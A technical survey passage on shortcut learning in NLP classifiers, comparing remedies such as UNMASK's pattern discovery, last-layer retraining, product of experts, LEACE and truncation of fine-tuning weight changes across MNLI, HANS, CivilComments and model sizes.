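One approach is to change more of the text. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) uses a language model to rewrite reviews with the opposite sentiment while keeping some resemblance to the original. These looser rewrites improved sentiment classification on both familiar data and data from other sources, and in some settings they worked better than human edits. They are also easier to vary. However, a freer rewrite may change irrelevant features along with the sentiment, in which case those features no longer occur equally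 often with both labels.

The other remedy keeps the narrow edits and changes the loss. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, agree that training on edits can make a model concentrate on the changed words and ignore the context. They add a contrastive loss on the representation of the whole text, so that the model also has to use features the editor left unchanged. On two human-edited datasets, this gave better out-of-distribution results than earlier methods. It should help most when the original texts already contain varied evidence, because even with a new loss, a model can't learn about numbers or negation from training pairs that hardly include them.

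## How well the remedies hold across datasets, architectures and model sizes

Most studies of these remedies use their own data and baseline, so the gains are hard to compare. Ravuru and Srivastava ran several remedies under one protocol with their system, UNMASK. It searches a dataset for possible shortcuts, checks which of them a trained model uses, and applies each remedy to the same models.

### How UNMASK finds a shortcut

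The system works in four stages:

1. **Executable patterns.** GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of Python that returns true or false, such as a check for 21 negation words in the hypothesis. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description.
2. **Statistical replication.** A program runs every pattern on the examples. It keeps a pattern only if the association with a label is significant in 70% of the examples and again in the other 30%. It then removes near-duplicates and keeps the ten best.
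3. **Verified edits.** GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without seeing the old label. The model counts as exploiting the pattern if its probability for the associated label drops by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.
4. **Group labels.** The same code sorts the training set by label and by whether the pattern is present, so nobody has to label the groups by hand.

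On MNLI, 625 proposals were reduced to ten patterns, and discovery and edits together cost less than $10. The discovery stages don't depend heavily on GPT-4o. When an open model, gpt-oss-120b, replaced it, the new model's proposals included nine of the same ten patterns.

BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa exploited six. The table lists six of the patterns, with the average drop in BERT's probability for the associated label.

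| Pattern | Label | Drop | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 6.8 | Yes | No |
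| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 6.7 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 7.4 | No | No |

The last pattern had a larger effect than the two above it, but it counted as unused because there were only 27 edited pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test with so few pairs had about a one in three chance of detecting the effect, so it is quite possible that BERT uses this pattern.

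Edits that pass verification can also be flawed. In one example, a hypothesis about temples in Nepal ends "because no one knows this construction style". The edited version says that temples "cannot" use the pagoda form because the style is "unknown". UNMASK's list of negation words contains "can't" but not "cannot", so the code counts the negation as removed. When a text contains several patterns, GPT-4o removes them together, so each drop is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes.

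Some of the 15-point drop from reducing word overlap may reflect harder examples rather than reliance on a shortcut. To leave at most two words in common with the premise, GPT-4o has to paraphrase most of the hypothesis, and recognising a paraphrase is part of the task.

### Did BERT really ignore sentiment words?

UNMASK found ten patterns in each of two film-review datasets, IMDB and SST-2, all of them lists of opinion words such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". Eight of the IMDB patterns and five of the SST-2 patterns occurred often enough to test, and BERT exploited none of these. The average change in probability was 0.67 points on IMDB and 0.26 on SST-2.

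Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the correct result, because the task measures opinion words. They also write that the models have learned to ignore these correlations, but the experiment only shows that BERT can do without a particular opinion word. GPT-4o had to remove "excellent" while keeping the review positive. IMDB reviews average 231 tokens, so plenty of other praise would have remained, and Cheng and colleagues found in book reviews that a word has less effect when others express the same opinion. SST-2 sentences average only 19 tokens, but GPT-4o often had to add other praise to keep them positive.

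Another of their experiments suggests that BERT does use opinion words. They applied LEACE, a method that erases chosen information from a model's internal representations, to the same patterns, and accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. They point out that the erasure removes more than the words themselves, but a loss of about 20 points would be odd if the model ignored opinion words.

On CivilComments, the same test gave the opposite result for similar words. UNMASK counts a list of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" as an exploited shortcut, although insults are evidence of toxicity in much the same way that "superb" is evidence of a good review. Removing these insults had the largest effect of any pattern, lowering the probability of "toxic" by about 67 points for BERT and 66 for RoBERTa. The results probably differ because the edits leave different amounts of other evidence. A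 comment can remain toxic without its insult, but the hostility may then be too subtle for the model to recognise. Mislabelled edits are a less likely explanation, since a human reviewer judged that 49 of 50 edited comments had kept their label.

The test therefore measures how much a model's confidence depends on a pattern when the correct label stays the same. Someone still has to decide whether the pattern is part of the task. The same problem arose when Ravuru and Srivastava searched RewardBench2, a collection of better and worse answers to prompts. The strongest pattern they found was a refusal in response to a prompt about personal information, which multiplied the odds that an answer was the better one by 161. In many of those cases, refusing may be the right answer.

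### Retraining only the last layer

One remedy that uses UNMASK's groups is Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposed. The idea is that ordinary training already teaches a network the genuine features as well as the spurious ones, and that only the last layer weighs them badly. The method has three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way. Write $h(x)$ for the list of numbers that enters its last layer.
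2. Freeze everything below the last layer.
3. Train a new last layer, with weights $W$ and offsets $b$, on a smaller dataset $\hat{D}$ in which all groups are equally common.

In the version that Ravuru and Srivastava mainly use, the third step minimises

$$\frac{1}{|\hat{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\hat{D}}\ell\big(W h(x)+b,\;y\big)+\lambda\|W\|^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the usual loss and the last term keeps the weights small.

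Suppose $h(x)$ has two entries: hostility, which is 1 if a comment is hostile, and mention, which is 1 if it mentions Muslims. The original last layer might compute a toxicity score of 2 × hostility + 1.5 × mention − 1. A friendly comment about Muslims then scores 0.5, and the model labels it toxic. Mentions of Muslims don't help predict toxicity in the balanced data, so the new layer gives them a weight near zero. The same comment now scores about −1.

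Last-layer retraining works only if the frozen layers represent hostility separately from the mention. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), which examines the method on images, identifies this as the method's main premise. If a shortcut has kept the network from learning the real feature, as in the XOR problem that LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed, a new last layer has no such feature to reweight.

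DFR normally needs a dataset that people have sorted into groups. For each verified pattern, UNMASK instead draws equal numbers of examples from every combination of pattern and label, then pools the draws. Each draw balances only its own pattern, so the pooled set may not be exactly balanced for any pattern.

### The best remedy on one task can be the worst on another

Ravuru and Srivastava compared DFR with several alternatives. Their product of experts uses a biased model whose only input is which patterns a text contains. Another version adds inverse propensity weights, so that rare combinations of pattern and label count more. SCER penalises the network for representing the shortcut in a way that predicts the label.

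The table shows accuracy on HANS and worst-group accuracy on CivilComments. Each figure is the mean of three training runs, followed by the standard deviation.

| Remedy | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.4 ± 1.7 | 74.5 ± 1.4 | 59.0 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 0.7 |
| DFR, last layer only | No gain | No gain | 71.8 ± 1.9 | 72.1 ± 0.3 |
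| DFR, all layers | 56.8 ± 3.5 | 76.7 ± 0.7 | 67.0 ± 2.7 | 71.8 ± 1.7 |
| Product of experts | 63.8 ± 4.1 | 78.0 ± 1.1 | 66.0 ± 1.0 | 64.9 ± 1.6 |
| Weighted product of experts | 65.0 ± 4.4 | 78.6 ± 0.6 | 64.7 ± 1.0 | 61.8 ± 0.3 |
| SCER | 59.6 ± 2.9 | 75.3 ± 1.2 | 67.1 ± 0.5 | 67.6 ± 0.9 |
| LEACE | 57.3 ± 4.2 | 71.6 ± 5.4 | 65.4 ± 0.9 | 64.6 ± 0.9 |

Weighted product of experts ranks first among the remedies on HANS, where it improves BERT by 12.58 points and RoBERTa by 4.08, but last on CivilComments. DFR on the last layer does the reverse. On CivilComments, it raises BERT's worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to 71.84% and lowers average accuracy by 1.6 points. It gives no improvement on HANS and lowers BERT's score on MNLI itself by 3.4 points.

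The difference between the two kinds of test probably doesn't explain the reversal, because DFR also did badly on MNLI's worst group. DFR lowered BERT's score there from 62.1% to 37.9%, while weighted product of experts raised it to 73.2%.

A better explanation is that the shortcuts differ. On CivilComments, the last layer can mostly ignore whether a comment mentions an identity. In NLI, the patterns are spread over three labels, and Ravuru and Srivastava argue that a new last layer is too simple to correct for them. This fits Joshi and colleagues' distinction between irrelevant and necessary features. Ignoring word overlap isn't enough to solve HANS, because a model must also identify who did what to whom.

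Even the best remedy, weighted product of experts, leaves most of the overlap problem unsolved for BERT. HANS has three types of non-entailment. In the first, the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in any order. In the second, it is a run of consecutive words from the premise, such as "The actor slept" from "The judge near the actor slept". In the third, it is a complete clause from the premise, such as "The actor slept" from "If the actor slept, the judge left". Weighted product of experts raised BERT's accuracy from 9.5% to 55.5% on the first type, from 1.4% to 19.3% on the second and from 5.3% to 34.7% on the third, which leaves the last two below chance.

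Ravuru and Srivastava also found that DFR reduced the effect of their verified edits on BERT by 62%, and product of experts reduced it by 52%. If a larger reduction meant better performance on HANS, DFR should have done at least as well there as product of experts. A classifier that has become less confident about everything would also react less to edits, so a smaller reaction doesn't prove that the model has learned the task better.

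### What the search for patterns adds

To test whether UNMASK's elaborate search was worthwhile, Ravuru and Srivastava replaced it with a list of the ten words most strongly associated with a label. On CivilComments, all ten were insults, and none of the eight identities was on the list. With DFR, BERT's worst-group accuracy was 64.8% using the word list, 68.2% when the list also went through UNMASK's statistical tests, and 71.8% using UNMASK's own patterns.

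With product of experts, however, the simple word list gave higher worst-group accuracy than UNMASK's patterns (69.3% versus 66.0%). The patterns made BERT more accurate on non-toxic comments and less accurate on toxic ones for all eight identities. Average accuracy across the 16 groups differed by less than half a point between the two methods. Worst-group accuracy depends on a single group, so it can make a shift between two kinds of error look like an overall loss.

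The causal test made little difference to how well the remedies worked. On BERT, one of the ten CivilComments patterns failed a stricter test in which the editor removed only that pattern. Excluding it raised DFR's score from 70.7% to 71.8%, well within the variation between runs. RoBERTa did marginally better with all ten. Testing whether a model uses a pattern is still informative, but these results don't show that it improves the remedies.

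### Other datasets and new tasks

The improvement on HANS did not carry over to SNLI, which has the same task and where BERT scored 80.1% after ordinary training and 80.0% with weighted product of experts. When Ravuru and Srivastava used the NLI models to classify film reviews without further training, most methods changed BERT's accuracy by less than a point. On news topics, both versions of product of experts lowered it by almost six points, though scores there varied by seven points or more between runs.

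Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tried to train a model that could avoid shortcuts in tasks it had never seen. Their 80-million-parameter transformer reads a series of labelled examples and then classifies a new one without changing its weights. In training, the examples contained a spurious correlation but the new item came from balanced data, so the shortcut didn't help classify it. On pictures of land and water birds, where the background is the shortcut, the model matched or beat ordinary training and Group-DRO. It also performed well on new tasks that had no shortcut, but not on new tasks that had one. Training on many artificial tasks helped, although the model still performed poorly when the new shortcut was severe. These experiments show that robustness on one task need not transfer to another, but they used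 images, so they don't show how a text model would perform.

### Different seeds, different results

The random seed determines the starting values of a classifier's new last layer and the order of the training examples. Changing the seed can greatly change accuracy on HANS, even when accuracy on MNLI hardly changes. With ordinary product of experts, BERT's accuracy on the first type of non-entailment was 51%, 75% and 37% in three runs that differed only in the seed.

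Even with standard deviations above 4 points, three runs are enough to show that weighted product of experts helps BERT on HANS. But the weighted version leads the unweighted one by only 1.2 points for BERT and 0.6 for RoBERTa, which is too little to show that the weighting itself helps. DFR's advantage over SCER on CivilComments is more certain, at more than 4 points for both models.

DFR's original penalty, which pushes many of the last layer's weights to exactly zero, gave unstable results with BERT but not with RoBERTa. BERT's accuracy on MNLI was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% in three runs, while RoBERTa's stayed between 87.3% and 87.6%. Ravuru and Srivastava found that in BERT's worst run, the retraining had reversed the sign of the weights for four of the patterns, so they switched to the penalty shown above.

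### Why the same model has different baselines

BERT's baseline on HANS ranges from 52.4% in Ravuru and Srivastava's study to 61.5% in Ren and Xiong's. This 9-point difference is as large as some of the gains that papers report. On MNLI's worst group, BERT's baseline is 62.1% in Ravuru and Srivastava's study and 67.9% in Zhou and Zhu's.

Different random seeds account for part of this, but the studies also train on different data. Sagawa and colleagues, for instance, used only about half of MNLI's pairs for training. Small groups also make the scores noisier. The worst group in Ravuru and Srivastava's test has 87 examples, so each example changes the score by more than a percentage point. Three of their remedies have the same average score for RoBERTa, 77.01%, because each classified an average of 67 of the 87 examples correctly.

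Training settings can also affect comparisons within a single study. Ravuru and Srivastava report training both models for five passes through the data, with 1,024 examples per update for BERT and 450 for RoBERTa. On all of MNLI, that is about 1,900 updates for BERT and 4,400 for RoBERTa. The learning rate rises from near zero over a warm-up period, which they list as 2,000 updates for BERT and 700 for RoBERTa. If those figures are right, BERT's training ended before its warm-up did. BERT still reached a normal 84.6% accuracy on MNLI, but some of the 22-point gap between the two models on HANS could come from this difference in warm-up rather than from pretraining.

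### What better pretraining changes

The versions of BERT and RoBERTa that Ravuru and Srivastava used are similar in size, with about 110 million and 125 million parameters, and differ mainly in pretraining. On HANS, RoBERTa scored 74.5% without any remedy, while BERT scored 73.1% with Residual Attention Debiasing, so switching to the better-pretrained model helped more than the remedy did.

On CivilComments, however, RoBERTa starts 3.3 points behind BERT, so better pretraining evidently doesn't protect against every shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that it may even lead a model to absorb associations between identities and toxicity more deeply, but a small difference between two models is weak evidence for that.

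Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that pretrained models generalise well from the few training examples that contradict a shortcut, which they offer as an explanation for why pretraining sometimes helps. When such examples were scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch. MNLI's 261 exceptions to the overlap rule may be enough for RoBERTa but not for BERT. Training on related tasks at the same time also improved accuracy on hard examples without reducing it on ordinary ones.

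Better pretraining can also reduce or remove the benefit of a remedy. RoBERTa gained only a third as much as BERT from weighted product of experts on HANS, and adding human-edited texts helped BERT slightly on MNLI but made RoBERTa worse. On CivilComments, however, RoBERTa gained more from DFR than BERT did (16.5 points versus 12.9).

### Are larger models less vulnerable?

In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters. They inserted a single token, such as a date, into training texts with one particular label. The token could then dominate the models' predictions, and neither a larger model nor longer training solved the problem.

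In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared model sizes in a more controlled way. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on two versions of each of nine datasets, one with a spurious pattern in 10% of the examples and the other with it in 90%. The tasks were arithmetic, answering questions about a document and following instructions, not text classification. They also compared three training methods: supervised fine-tuning, which imitates good answers; DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers; and KTO, which learns from answers marked as good or bad.

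In the first three rows below, the spurious pattern was that the preferred response to a question was "no answer". In the next two rows, the correct answer to every affected arithmetic problem was between 1 and 5. Each cell shows accuracy with 10% spurious examples, then with 90%.

| Dataset and training method | 3 billion | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No answer", supervised | 44.2 → 12.2 | 48.2 → 13.3 | 47.2 → 7.0 |
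| "No answer", KTO | 28.2 → 21.9 | 29.7 → 6.9 | 34.1 → 31.2 |
| "No answer", DPO | 26.7 → 26.9 | 31.3 → 25.0 | 34.8 → 33.3 |
| Answers from 1 to 5, supervised | 48.2 → 54.6 | 51.0 → 62.6 | 62.2 → 75.8 |
| Answers from 1 to 5, KTO | 71.4 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 75.2 | 87.6 → 82.0 |

The largest model lost the most in the first row and little in the second, so the training method mattered more than size. Supervised models did better on arithmetic with more spurious examples. Shuieh and colleagues say that larger models may be more robust overall but call the evidence inconclusive, and their figures support that caution. Nearly every model scored close to zero on two of the instruction datasets. Averaged over the other seven datasets and all three methods, the loss was 2.5 points for the 3-billion model, 4.0 for the 8-billion model and 2.0 for the 70-billion model. They evaluated 162 models, with one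 run per setting, so the effect of the random seed is unknown.

### Removing part of what fine-tuning changed

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, tested a remedy on classifiers of three sizes. They start with the change that fine-tuning makes to each weight matrix and split it into simple parts, a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{fine-tuned}}-W_{\text{base}}=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$$

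Each part responds to inputs along one direction, $v_i$, and produces an output along another, $u_i$. The number $\sigma_i$ is its strength. The method keeps only the $k$ strongest parts and adds them back to the original weights:

$$\widetilde{W}=W_{\text{base}}+\sum_{i\le k}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

For example, suppose fine-tuning made a layer respond to hostile language with strength 3 and to identity terms with strength 1. Keeping only the strongest part of that change preserves the new response to hostile language and returns the response to identity terms to what it was before fine-tuning. The method relies on the shortcut being mostly in the weaker parts of the change, which Sun and Troitskii infer from the method's results.

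The table shows how much the method reduced the gap between accuracy on examples that follow the shortcut and accuracy on examples that break it, while lowering accuracy by less than 2 points.

| Model | CivilComments | MNLI | FEVER | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 68% | 41% | 42% | 45% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 42% | 23% | 34% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 60% | 45% | 44% | 38% |

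The gap shrank in all 12 cases. According to the paper's summary, the reduction on CivilComments is up to fivefold, but the largest reduction here is 68%, or about threefold. The two Qwen models benefited about equally, although one is 14 times the size of the other.

Sun and Troitskii chose what share of parts to keep, between 5% and 20%, by measuring the gap on data with known groups, although they present the method as needing no group labels. The truncation itself needs none, but a user without such data would have to guess what share to keep.

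Some of the benefit may also come from undoing the fine-tuning. In one experiment with the 0.5-billion Qwen model, Sun and Troitskii put a marker at the start of every negative IMDB review and no positive one. The fine-tuned model scored 51% on reviews where the marker was uninformative. Keeping only 5% of the parts raised this to 87%, almost exactly the model's score before fine-tuning. They acknowledge that they can't say how much of the improvement on the other datasets comes from removing the shortcut and how much from moving back towards the original model. Keeping random parts, or only the weakest, worked less well, so the order of the parts matters.

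Truncating only the feed-forward layers achieved much of the effect of full truncation for the 0.5-billion-parameter model on CivilComments, but no single group of layers was enough to do so for the 7-billion-parameter model. A remedy that corrects only attention could therefore leave much of a shortcut in place.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, also look for shortcuts in the weight changes, but act during training. They first fine-tune a model normally and use its weights to identify an unwanted factor, such as political slant. They then train again while blocking any new reliance on that factor. They leave the pretrained model's existing information about the factor intact, because the task may need it. This can matter, since using LEACE to erase the patterns from BERT's representations lowered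 its MNLI score by about 15 points. The method reduced political drift in a model trained on financial advice, and harmful answers in models trained on insecure code or bad medical advice. These tests looked at generated text, so it is still unclear how well the method would work on a classifier's shortcuts.

### The untested range

The largest model in UNMASK's comparison of remedies is RoBERTa, with 125 million parameters. Causal Attention Tuning was tested on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the experiments that switched off upper attention layers used models of about that size. Shuieh and colleagues showed how spurious training data can affect the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but they did not try to repair it. There appear to be no published tests of a causal remedy on the largest current models, and the results for smaller models are too inconsistent to extrapolate to larger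 ones.
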